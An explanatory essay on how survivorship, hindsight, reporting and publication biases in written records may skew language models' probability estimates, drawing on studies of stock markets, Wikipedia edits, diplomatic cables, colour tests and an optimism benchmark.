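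For *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Jorion and Goetzmann (1999) collected share prices for 39 countries from 1921 to 1996. Adjusted for inflation and excluding dividends, US prices rose 4.3% a year, the fastest of any country. The median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, one dollar grows to about $23 at the US rate and $1.80 at the median rate.

The comparison exaggerates the problem for someone who invests worldwide, because the median gives small and large markets equal weight. When Jorion and Goetzmann weighted the other countries by the size of their economies, the average was 3.39%, less than a percentage point below the US figure.

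Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, doubt that survival explains much of the high US return. They argue that a large bias would require an unrealistically high chance that a market fails. A simple calculation supports this. If failed markets lose everything and half of all markets fail within 75 years, the average final wealth in the surviving markets is twice the average for all markets, but that adds only 0.9 percentage points to the annual growth rate. To add three points, almost nine in ten markets would have to fail. Li and Xu's objection is weaker against Jorion and Goetzmann's comparison, where the bias could arise without other markets disappearing, because researchers paid most attention to the best one.

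### The chance of losing money

In that example, looking only at survivors changes the average growth rate by less than a percentage point, but it lowers the apparent chance of losing everything from 50% to zero. This misleads someone estimating the risk of disaster much more than someone estimating the average return.

Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2022), in *Stocks for the long run?*, measured this distortion in real markets, using data on 39 developed countries from 1841 to 2019. They kept failures in the sample by including periods of war, hyperinflation and exchange closure that earlier researchers had often left out. They also classified countries as developed using economic measures that people could plausibly have known at the time, so a later decline did not remove a country from the sample. They then simulated many 30-year investments by drawing at random from about 2,700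 years of returns across all the countries, and did the same with US data alone.

In the broad sample, an investor has a 12.1% chance of losing money after inflation over 30 years, compared with 1.2% in the US sample. The worst 5% of outcomes in the broad sample turn one dollar into 47 cents or less, and the worst 1% leave 14 cents or less. Anarkulova and colleagues point to Japan, which had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989 and whose investors lost 21% after inflation over the next 30 years. Based on US history alone, the chance of a result that bad would be 0.5%.

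Missing failures may not explain the whole gap between 12.1% and 1.2%. The United States might be a safer place to invest. Its record could also owe a lot to luck, because a century of data contains only three separate 30-year periods. An investor who had read only about the US market could not tell which explanation was true.

The US figure implies odds of a gain about eleven times as high as the broad sample does. This distortion is larger than the fivefold difference in coverage used to illustrate the theory. It is also easy to miss with a standard accuracy measure such as the Brier score. If the true chance of loss is 12.1%, a forecaster who always says 12.1% can expect a score of 0.106, and one who always says 1.2% can expect 0.118. The second forecaster understates the risk by a factor of ten, but the expected score is only about 0.012 worse.

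### When failed firms vanish, risk looks wise

People who write about management rarely have a list of all the firms that tried a strategy. Failed firms disappear, and books and the business press concentrate on successful ones. Jerker Denrell argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that this produces false beliefs about what works. Risky practices can appear to improve performance even if they have no effect on it on average.

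The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the argument. Half the firms choose a cautious strategy and half a risky one, such as putting everything into a single product. Firms that lose money close.

| | Cautious firms | Risky firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number that start | 100 | 100 |
| Earn 30% | 0 | 50 |
| Earn 10% | 100 | 0 |
| Lose 20% | 0 | 50 |
| Average return, all firms | 10% | 5% |
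| Average return, survivors | 10% | 30% |

The risky strategy is worse on average, but it looks three times as good among the survivors. An author who studied only the most profitable firms would find that they had all taken the big risk.

Unequal coverage of restaurants still left the promising ones ranked above the doubtful ones. Here the missing failures distort the base rate and also reverse the ranking, because one strategy produces all of the worst outcomes and the data omit them. A model that learned from such a record would be too optimistic about bold plans in particular, so subtracting the same amount from all its forecasts would not correct the error.

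In an article for Stanford's business school, Denrell told Krakovsky (2004) that the idea came to him at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning support for projects others doubted. Denrell thought people would need the same qualities "in order to fail spectacularly". He also blamed hindsight, because we tend to call the same decision reckless in a failed firm and visionary in a successful one, even when we know just as much about both.

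### What carries over to text

The same distortion should appear wherever people write less about things that fail. Kong and colleagues expect it in financial news, since coverage tends to follow companies that are active and attract investors. Of the 164 papers they reviewed on language models in finance, only 1.2% mention survivorship bias. Ignoring this bias can affect even ordinary tests of trading strategies. When Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) added delisted shares and longer periods to such tests in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, the models' reported advantage shrank.

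The size of the bias in financial records can't be used to estimate how far a language model's probabilities will be off. A bias of one percentage point a year in fund returns, for example, depends on how often funds close and how badly they performed before closing.

Researchers can correct for missing failures when another source records them, but in most cases none does. Elton and colleagues had a directory from the 1970s, and Agarwal and colleagues had compulsory filings. Government records include failed restaurants and registered companies, so researchers can at least check a model's answers about those. But nobody keeps a register of abandoned novels, diets that people gave up or business ideas that never became companies, so there may be no true rate to compare a model's answers with.

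Text also covers funds less evenly than a database, which usually gives each fund one entry. Writers can devote thousands of pages to a single case. Long-Term Capital Management's final losses were missing from the index, yet its collapse was front-page news and became the subject of a bestselling book. Someone relying on the index would underestimate the danger of hedge funds, while someone relying on newspapers and books might overestimate it. Most failures are less dramatic. Of the 725 mutual funds that disappeared from Carhart and colleagues' data, 417 merged into another fund, which seldom makes news. A model trained on text could therefore give too high a probability to a spectacular collapse and too low a probability to a fund doing poorly for a few years and quietly disappearing.

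## Hindsight in historical writing and encyclopaedias

Lost wars stay in the history books, unlike the returns of failed mutual funds, which disappear from the record, but every historian who describes a lost war knows who won. The earlier example of the hard-working restaurant owner used invented numbers to show how a writer's knowledge of the outcome could mislead a model. The size of any real effect depends on how far knowing an outcome shifts people's judgement, and on how much of that shift gets into their writing.

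### The Gurkha war

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes an experiment in which 100 students in Jerusalem read a short passage about the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They learned that the Gurkhas were brave but only about 12,000 strong, and that British officers became cautious only after sharp reverses. Twenty students read only the passage. The other 80, in four groups of 20, also read a sentence stating how the war ended, with a different ending for each group. All the students then estimated, from the information in the passage, how likely each of the four endings had been.

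| Ending | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other students and other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the outcome about doubled its odds on average, and raised them by a larger factor when the outcome had seemed unlikely. Only 2.1% of the students who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

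The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. In a Hebrew-speaking group, the British officers' late caution scored 4.28 among students who had read no ending, 5.78 among those who had read that the British won and 4.11 among those who had read that the Gurkhas won, although the fact was the same in every case.

An outcome is some evidence of how likely it was, so people who know it can reasonably give it a higher estimate. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four indistinguishable wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas then win a fifth, the judge can reasonably raise their chance from 50% to, say, 60%. The mistake would be for the judge to believe they would have given the higher figure without knowing the fifth result. Fischhoff told another 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their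 estimates for that ending were still 9.2 percentage points above those of students who hadn't known it. Students who tried to guess what uninformed students would say did little better.

People also misremember their own forecasts. In early 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. The estimates they remembered were higher than the originals for events they thought had happened, and lower for the rest. Events they had originally called very unlikely happened more often than their estimates implied, but almost none of the events they remembered calling very unlikely took place.

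Hindsight bias makes remembered forecasts look more skilful than the original ones. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 events a 30% chance, and 30 of them happen. If memory doubles the odds of each actual outcome, the forecasters will recall giving 46% to the events that happened and 18% to those that didn't. The average recalled forecast is 26%, still close to the actual rate of 30%, but the Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.11. A model trained on memoirs containing such numbers might learn that something about the 30 events justified a higher forecast, though the forecasters saw no difference at the time.

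Fischhoff's factor of two is a rough guide, and attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 participants, repeating the version in which people try to ignore the outcome. Seda and colleagues, who reported one of the failures in 2025, concluded that the original experiment has low replicability. Hindsight bias in general has broader support. The psychologist Ina von der Beck (2018), in *I knew it all along*, cites studies that found it in children and adults, experts and novices, and in judgements about elections, medical diagnoses and business start-ups.

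Hindsight bias seems to depend on whether people can explain what happened. According to the review *Hätte die Geschichte auch anders verlaufen können?* ("Could history have gone differently?") by von der Beck, Oeberst and colleagues, the bias does not appear when people find no explanation, or when chance alone was clearly responsible. It grows with the need for an explanation and shrinks when people deliberately think through other ways events could have gone. If another outcome is very easy to imagine, the bias can reverse, making the event seem less predictable afterwards than it did before.

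People can show hindsight bias without being sure of the outcome. In von der Beck's dissertation research, a plausible guess about what had happened produced a bias of similar size. After flight MH370 disappeared in 2014, for example, people could form theories about its fate and reinterpret earlier events to fit them. An article written before the facts are settled can therefore contain hindsight bias too.

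### Wikipedia before and after the event

Historians and encyclopaedia writers often explain outcomes, so their work should be prone to this bias. Researchers can test this directly on Wikipedia, which keeps old versions of its articles. Von der Beck, Oeberst and colleagues compared three versions of German Wikipedia articles related to recent events: the last before the event, the first after it, and one from eight weeks later. Few events have their own article before they happen, so the researchers used closely related ones. For the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, they used the article on the power plant.

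In their first study, two people rated how strongly each version suggested that the event would happen, on a scale from 1 to 5. Across 17 events, the eight-week versions were rated clearly higher than the earlier ones. The first versions after the event were not, and many of them only briefly reported what had happened, without explaining it. For six of the events, the ratings did not change.

The Fukushima article shows how the change came about. Before the disaster, its two main sections covered accidents and technical data about the reactors. Eight weeks after it, the article also had sections on the risks of that type of plant, design flaws, poor protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, and covered-up incidents. Much of this information had been public before the disaster, but nobody had added it to the article.

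A Wikipedia article can follow the site's rules on neutral wording and reliable sources and still make a disaster look inevitable. Von der Beck and colleagues found only one phrase in their first set of articles that openly expressed hindsight. The articles gave the impression of inevitability by explaining in detail what had happened and leaving out facts that had pointed the other way. A program that searched for phrases such as "it was bound to happen" would have missed nearly all of this hindsight bias.

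The second study covered 30 events, five from each of six categories: elections, official decisions, personal decisions, scientific discoveries, sports and disasters. Ten people rated the articles. This time only the disaster articles changed. The raters' own hindsight probably did not cause this, because the result was the same for little-known events, where they rated the earliest version of the article before learning what happened. Still, the evidence that disasters differ from the other categories comes mainly from five events.

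Some of the same researchers later followed a single state election. They found hindsight bias in the people they surveyed before and after the vote, but none in the Wikipedia article. Von der Beck and colleagues suggest that disasters are different because they come without warning and do harm, which creates a strong demand for explanations.

If other retrospective text resembles Wikipedia, hindsight should distort a model's probabilities for disasters more than those for elections or sports. After the accident at Fukushima, editors had more reason to list the plant's design flaws than to list similar flaws at plants that ran safely. A model trained on such articles could learn too strong an association between design flaws and disasters, and so overestimate the danger when a user describes a plant with one of those flaws. The survivorship examples predict the opposite error for restaurants,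 where a model would underestimate the chance of failure. The articles alone cannot show whether models overestimate danger in this way.

### How the bias passes from writers to readers

Von der Beck's dissertation traced hindsight bias from writers to their texts to readers. More biased authors wrote more biased articles. Having several authors may not reduce the bias, because earlier research cited by von der Beck found that groups show at least as much hindsight bias as individuals.

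Biased articles also bias their readers. In experiments described by von der Beck and colleagues, people rated the disaster as more likely after reading a biased article than they had before. Their estimates were also higher than those of people who had read an unbiased article or none. *Hindsight Bias after Reading Wikipedia Articles across Cultures* tested the two Fukushima versions on 446 people from Germany, Singapore, the United States, Vietnam, Japan and Sweden, and on another 144 from the United States and Vietnam. The later version increased readers' hindsight bias.

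A reader who learns about Fukushima from the later article and then writes about nuclear safety can repeat the article's selection of facts in text that looks like an independent source. Training on both texts would expose a model to the same warning signs twice.

### True sentences that nobody could have written at the time

The sentence "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is true, but nobody could have written it in 1618, because it describes the war by its length, which nobody knew until it ended in 1648. The philosopher Arthur Danto used the term "narrative sentences" for sentences that describe one event by referring to a later one. "She opened the first of her four restaurants in 1998" is another example. Historians could hardly explain why an event mattered without such sentences.

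There is nothing wrong with a narrative sentence, since it contains no claim about what people expected. A writer or reader makes an error by treating the later event as something that people at the time should have seen coming. Historians disagree about whether particular events were foreseeable. Some critics of British and French policy towards Hitler have argued that war was foreseeable by the Munich Agreement of 1938 at the latest. Others have answered that the war resulted from many small, independent decisions whose combined effect nobody could have predicted.

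*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), which tests whether language models can find passages that might bias a reader, offers a practical rule for identifying hindsight bias. A writer may say that analysts were divided when a policy began and that the critics turned out to be right. A passage is biased if it omits that early uncertainty and presents the failure as having been obvious from the start. By this rule, "the Thirty Years War began in 1618" is harmless, because only the war's name depends on hindsight.

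Fettach and De Bie had two trained annotators apply this rule, along with rules for eight other biases, to 50 English news articles. The articles were a random sample from a collection that was released for a 2023 research competition and covered topics including COVID-19, climate change, migration and the war in Ukraine. After Fettach resolved the annotators' disagreements, 11 of the 50 articles contained hindsight bias, in 19 passages averaging 13 words each. That is 22% of the articles but less than 1% of the words. Because the sample is small, the share of articles with hindsight bias in the whole collection could plausibly be from 13% to 35%, and the share could differ in news on less disputed topics.

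The count probably understates the problem, because the annotators marked only bias they could locate in particular words, and most of the bias in the Wikipedia articles came from the choice of facts. Even explicit passages were difficult to mark. The two annotators agreed fairly well on which articles contained hindsight bias, but they agreed less on the exact words than they did for any other bias.

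Language models do worse. Fettach and De Bie gave six recent models ten annotated articles as examples and asked them to find the biases in the rest. On average, the models found hindsight bias in 7.5 articles instead of 11, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found it in only 1.7. A developer who used one of these models to filter hindsight out of training text would leave much of it in.

Even a perfect filter of this kind would keep the narrative sentences, which repeatedly pair the revolt of 1618 with its consequences. A model trained on them may struggle to estimate how likely a long war seemed that year, because it would have to discount the outcome, as Fischhoff's students tried and mostly failed to do. A model time-locked to the year before the war would not have to discount it.

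### What diplomats thought would matter

Historians also choose which events to write about when they already know how those events turned out. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". This practice combines hindsight bias with survivorship bias, since the forces that lost get less space.

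Danto had a more basic reason for thinking that the selection depends on hindsight. He imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened so far and can analyse it without limit. Even this chronicler could not say which current events future historians will find important, because their judgement will depend on things that haven't happened yet. Anyone who lists apparent counterexamples from memory is choosing from the events that historians kept, such as the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall, which people called historic straight away and still do.

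*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on a nearly complete record, a collection of 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians selected 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for the official documentary history of US foreign policy. To measure how important each cable had seemed when it was sent, Risi and colleagues combined 22 pieces of information recorded with it, such as its classification and whether its author had marked it for high-level attention.

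In the full archive, the cables with the highest scores were only four percentage points more likely to appear in the official history than those with the lowest. Scientific American called this a weak correspondence, but historians chose so few cables that even a 4% chance of selection is about 45 times the average. The diplomats had a good sense of what might matter, but important cables were so rare that most of those they treated as important turned out not to matter.

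In 1979, 770 cables met the score threshold that best balanced false alarms against missed cables. Historians later chose 17 of them, about 2%. Risi and colleagues then trained a program on the text of the 1973–78 cables and the historians' selections for those years, as a rough substitute for the ideal chronicler. It picked out 200 cables from 1979, of which historians had chosen 27, or 13.5%. The cables therefore contained useful information that the diplomats' own ratings did not capture, but 173 of the program's 200 choices were still false alarms.

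This only partly supports Danto. A better program might make fewer errors, and some errors may reflect the historians' tastes or lack of space rather than events nobody could foresee. A cable is also an imperfect substitute for an event, since one negotiation can produce dozens of cables.

The false alarms matter for a model's probabilities whether or not Danto was right. The official history includes the 17 cables from 1979 that seemed important to diplomats and turned out to be. The other 753 that seemed important are only in the archive. Someone who reads only the official history would therefore think diplomats were very good at judging what would matter, although they were right about one time in 45. A model trained on histories rather than archives could likewise become overconfident about warnings.

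Reading more histories would not correct the error, because the historians' selection depends on what happened later. The archive can correct it, as the old directories did for closed mutual funds, and the State Department has released the archive for these years.

### Documents that no longer exist

No such archive exists for most of the past. Archivists have limited time and space, so they keep what they expect to be valuable. Fires, floods and wars destroy part of what they keep. Whether a document survives also depends on who owned it and why they wanted it. An abbey had good reason to keep the deed to its land for centuries, but little reason to keep letters about a plan it had dropped.

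Scholars can sometimes estimate how much has disappeared. Ecologists estimate how many species they have failed to observe from the numbers they have seen only once or twice, and literary historians have applied the same method to medieval works. If f1 works survive in exactly one copy and f2 works survive in exactly two, a standard estimate of the number of lost works is

f1² / (2 × f2).

Suppose 100 works survive in one copy and 40 in two. The estimate is 100² / (2 × 40) = 125 lost works. If many works came within one copy of vanishing, many others probably did vanish. The true number is probably higher if some works were much more at risk than others. Kalai and Vempala's theorem about hallucination relies on a related estimate.

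How lost works affect a model's probabilities depends on what those works contained, which a count of them doesn't show. Documents lost purely by chance leave a smaller body of text that is no more skewed than the original. But if people discarded the records of failed ventures first, the surviving text makes success look more common than it was.

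## Do models inherit the frequencies of text?

A model trained on a skewed record may be able to correct for the skew. Researchers test this by comparing models' judgements with frequencies known from other sources, such as lifetime statistics, the colours of fruit and survey results.

### More words about murder than about breathing

Gordon and Van Durme found many more mentions of won races than lost ones in web text. In the same text, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times, but "breathed" appears only 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. They explain that people leave out what their readers already know, so a writer is more likely to mention that a man has one leg than that he has two.

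Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense knowledge, was an early case of a computer system misled by survivorship. It once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people it included from that time were famous.

Gordon and Van Durme compared mentions of crashes in the same text with US transport statistics for 2006. The last column gives the number of mentions per crash.

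| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions of crashes or accidents | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 388,000 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,000 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 80 million | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text covers other years and countries too, so the last column is only a rough guide. But a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. Someone who judged danger by counting mentions would think flying riskier than motorcycling, even though a motorcycle is about 650 times as likely as a plane to crash per mile.

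Newspapers have a similar skew. In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared press coverage of causes of death with the number of people each cause killed. *Charting Death*, a web project on the same subject, quotes their finding that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicides did, but homicides got about three times as many articles. Homicides therefore got nearly 3,000 times as many articles per death as diseases did.

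Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) repeats the comparison for 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of those deaths but only 7% of the coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News's website. Homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage. Terrorism killed 16 people, and its share of the New York Times's coverage was over 18,000 times its share of the deaths. The three outlets differ in politics but covered the causes in similar proportions, so adding more outlets like these to a model's training text would not reduce the skew.

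A model that learned these frequencies would overestimate the risk of being murdered and underestimate the risk of dying of heart disease. The first error looks pessimistic and the second optimistic, but both occur because people tend to write about what is unusual.

A model that learns from people's estimates of frequency could inherit a further error. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how often various causes kill. Respondents overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones, so their estimates were too close together, which is the opposite of overconfidence. They also exaggerated some particular causes whatever their true frequency.

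### Early models added to the skew

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are now very old models. They used published US statistics to estimate how often people do various things in a lifetime, from blinking to dying, and compared those estimates with counts from web text and with the models' scores for the same verbs. All three models matched the estimates less closely than the text counts did. On a measure of mismatch where zero is perfect, the text counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa scored 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 each scored 3.77.

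The models estimated the frequency of some common actions, such as eating, better than the text counts did, because they could score actions that writers rarely mention. But they exaggerated the frequency of rare events, such as dying, even more than the text did. Shwartz and Choi suspect that the errors reflect each model's training text. BERT's included Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people, and BERT overestimated dying. RoBERTa was trained on web text and overestimated newsworthy events, such as being murdered or arrested.

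When asked to fill in the missing word in "The person ___", BERT gave "wins" and "won" a combined probability of 19%, "loses" and "lost" 5%, and "dies" and "died" 22%. The sentence is too vague to have a true rate, so these numbers don't measure an error, but they show how a model could overrate both success and death and underrate everything in between.

Gordon and Van Durme had hoped that sentences about surprises would help show what normally happens. For example, "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that people who crash usually get hurt. Shwartz and Choi added such sentences to a test in which models chose the more likely cause or effect of an event. Accuracy usually fell, partly because the word "not" had little effect on the models.

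Colours make a cleaner test because almost anyone knows what colour common objects are. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", because writers have little reason to mention that a banana is yellow. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people how often 521 familiar objects come in each of 11 colours, then put the same question to 14 models trained only on text. The models' colour rankings had a correlation of about 0.63 with how often each colour was paired with the object in text, but only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's answers. The models did worst on objects with one typical colour, whose colour writers are least likely to mention.

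At first, making models larger didn't seem to help. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the tests to shapes, materials and sizes and found no benefit from larger models. Models also trained on images did better, as in Paik and colleagues' tests, but still showed some reporting bias.

### Larger models learned that bananas are yellow

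The models in those studies had at most a few billion parameters. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, ran the colour test on models with up to 540 billion. The largest, Google's PaLM, was correct about the most typical colour for 64.9% of the objects when given five worked examples. Picking the colour that appears most often beside each object's name in books is correct for 36.3%. For objects with one typical colour, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 was correct for 82.3%, compared with 43.9% for the method based on books.

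As models grew, their answers at first matched the text counts more closely. Beyond about 100 billion parameters, the answers agreed better with people's judgements than with the counts. This is good evidence that a model trained on text can do more than repeat the text's frequencies.

This result is weaker evidence that large models correct for skew in general. Liu and colleagues began their question with "It is known that most", and they point out that a model may have learned how people use the word "most". Writers who begin a sentence with "most bananas" describe typical bananas, so a model can use that pattern to answer correctly, regardless of how often green bananas appear in other text. The same pattern could produce a wrong answer about restaurants, because people often write that "most restaurants fail in their first year", which is false.

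The prompt also mattered. Without the worked examples, PaLM's accuracy was 42.6%, not far above that of the text counts. People who ask a model about a new restaurant seldom supply five similar questions with correct answers.

The colour test also doesn't require accurate probabilities. A model can get full marks for bananas by ranking yellow first, whether it estimates that 60% or 95% of them are yellow. An estimate of a restaurant's chances needs to distinguish between such probabilities.

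Models still had difficulty judging how likely events are. On average, the models that Kauf and colleagues tested picked a possible event over an impossible one in 96% of pairs, but they picked the likelier of two possible events in only 78%, compared with 95% for people. The models' scores for these events had a correlation of only 0.17 with people's plausibility ratings. Larger models did better here too, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters, reached only 84%.

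### Does scale remove the effect?

More recent tests show that frequency clearly matters, but that something else decides most of the individual errors. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) returned to colours, measuring the gap in training frequency between them and testing whether it predicted colour bias in four small models of up to 8 billion parameters. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap multiplied the odds of bias by between 5.7 and 9.3. But the gap predicted individual cases poorly, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

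*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) finds that adding parameters and data alone does not teach models trained on images and captions kinds of reasoning that captions seldom express. Giving caption writers different instructions showed more promise. According to the paper, the trend might change at much larger sizes, as it did for colours between Zhang and colleagues' study and Liu and colleagues' study.

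Larger models can also be more accurate without being less biased toward popular answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured this bias on multiple-choice questions with a correlation that is more negative when the bias is stronger. Accuracy rose across Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, but the correlation stayed between −0.82 and −0.89. Three leading models of 2024 and 2025, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored between −0.52 and −0.65. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, had the weakest bias at −0.41. Reasoning may reduce the bias more than size alone, although these models also differ in other ways.

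Population statistics come closer to the base rates a forecaster needs. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko (2025) tested whether models know the distributions that describe real populations. Plečko concluded that they perform poorly and do not pick up such statistics naturally from their training. According to Plečko, this also limits what models can know about the effects of interventions, because that depends partly on knowing what happens without intervention.

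*Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It had GPT and Gemini models answer a health survey as if they were residents of Colorado and Mississippi, then compared their answers with real ones. The average differences between the distributions ranged from 0.022 to 0.046, where zero means identical. The models reproduced Mississippians' worse health and Coloradans' better health, though they slightly exaggerated the latter.

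Despite those averages, both models substantially underestimated the share of people with no health insurance, an error that would matter to anyone planning health services. People without insurance might appear less often in text about insurance, as closed restaurants do in restaurant guides. But a general bias toward good outcomes can't fully explain the errors, because the models also underestimated the share with private insurance.

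A low average error can also be less impressive than it looks. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models with a baseline that predicts the overall average survey result for every group. The models were more accurate than this baseline in only 7 of 164 comparisons. The baseline has an advantage because it comes from the real survey results, which the models had to estimate. Even so, much of the models' apparent accuracy came from being near the overall average.

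The models' forecasts partly captured the differences between groups. On a separate score for structure, which gives zero to a forecast that is the same for everyone, the models scored above zero in 134 of the 164 comparisons. If the text over-represented some answers by a similar factor in every group, we would expect this combination of partly correct differences and wrong levels. Post-training could produce the same pattern, and the comparison with a baseline can't distinguish between the two explanations.

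None of these surveys measures the risk of death, where the skew in the news is largest. A direct test would be to ask a model how many people die of each cause and check whether its errors follow the coverage ratios that Our World in Data calculated. But the official figures are easy to find online, so a model might just repeat them. A better test would use the figures indirectly, for example by asking which of two causes probably killed a person of a given age.

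### Large companies

Two finance studies from 2025 report that models favour large companies, which might be a result of survivorship. According to Kong and colleagues' summary, Lee and colleagues found that models tend to favour large companies' shares when the evidence conflicts, and Dimino and colleagues found that models become more confident as firm size increases. Kong and colleagues connect these results to training text that over-represents large, well-known firms that survived.

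Size is a doubtful proxy for survival, however. A company has to survive for a while to grow large, but a family restaurant that has been open for forty years has also survived, and hardly anyone writes about it. Large firms also fail, as Long-Term Capital Management did. A preference for large companies could come from how much is written about them, even if the text left out no failures.

Survivorship bias might even lead models to favour small firms. If large companies' failures get heavy coverage and small ones' almost none, as happens with funds, a model would underestimate the risk of failure mainly among small firms and might overestimate it among large ones. If models still favour large firms, familiarity or the tone of the coverage seems a better explanation than unreported failures.

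The preference might also be correct. Large companies may be safer investments in some respects, and a model trained on more text about a company has some reason to be more confident about it. The extra confidence is an error only if the model's accuracy doesn't rise to match. A researcher could check this by taking every company listed on some date, including those that later failed, and comparing the model's forecasts with the outcomes separately for large and small firms.

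*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models' attitudes to politicians, countries and companies. It found negative associations with property, defence and pharmaceutical companies across languages, and stronger biases in larger models than in smaller ones. The audit did not test forecasts of failure, but it is another reason not to assume that a preference between companies will fade as models grow.

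### Null results in science

Scientific journals also leave out failures, because they publish positive findings more readily than null results (experiments that find no clear effect). *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* argued that this makes most experiments look successful. It should also distort a model's predictions of how large effects are.

Suppose a teaching method raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and 100 teams each run an experiment that estimates the effect with a standard error of 0.1. Journals publish only positive, statistically significant estimates, which here are those above 0.196. They publish about 52 of the teams, whose average estimate is 0.28, about 40% above the true effect. Now suppose 100 other teams test a method that has no effect. Journals publish two or three of them by chance, with an average estimate of about 0.23.

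The useful method and the useless one appear to have similar effects in the journals. A model that learned effect sizes from published papers would overestimate both, especially the useless one. It could do better by accounting for the number of papers on each method, since 52 teams reported success with the useful one and only two or three with the useless one. But the model has no such count when a user describes a new method.

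Testing this prediction requires experiments that researchers report whatever the outcome. Some journals make this possible by accepting a study before its authors collect the data. A model can have this error even if its predictions correlate highly with the actual effects. For example, a model that added 0.2 to every true effect would have a correlation of 1 but would predict a benefit from every treatment that does nothing. Researchers therefore need to report the average error, and report it separately for null results.

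Even if a model clearly tends to predict positive findings, publication bias may not be the cause. The question usually describes an idea that somebody thought promising enough to test, and an assistant may have learned in post-training to encourage its users. A cleaner test would be to train two otherwise identical base models, one on the published papers alone and the other on the same papers plus the missing null results, and compare their predictions for new experiments.

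## Success, failure and the effect of post-training

When an assistant overrates a new restaurant's chances, the cause could be its training text or its post-training. The base model should already make the error if it comes from the text, but not if it comes from post-training. Several developers release both the base model and the assistant. Both learned from the same text, so any difference between them must come from post-training.

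### One situation, two questions

OptimismBench, Cho and Koshiyama's test, describes 60 invented situations from study, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and projects at work. In one, a student is preparing for a final exam. The student has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but finds some topics less familiar than others. The researchers ask a model how likely the student is to pass. Separately, they give it the same description and ask how likely the student is not to pass. They repeat each question five to ten times and calculate

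skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and, when asked the other way, a 20% chance of failing. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so the skew is 72 − 80 = −8. Across all 60 situations, the model's average skew was +10.0.

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimism and a negative one pessimism. Of the 16 assistants in their main test, 14 were optimistic, with skews ranging from +4.2 points for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were pessimistic. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was optimistic, at +6.1.

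Another 15 questions contained enough information to determine the probability, such as one about a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. Every model gave the stated figure, and the skew was zero. The inconsistency appeared only when a model had to estimate the probability itself.

### The formula treats success and failure alike

The "optimism" score measures a lean toward whichever outcome the question names, much like the "yes" bias that also affects forecasts. Its formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if success and failure change places, so a consistent lean toward success cancels out. A model that gave every student a 90% chance of passing and a 10% chance of failing would score zero, even if half of the students failed. A model that gave a 60% chance to both passing and failing would score +20, although it favours neither outcome.

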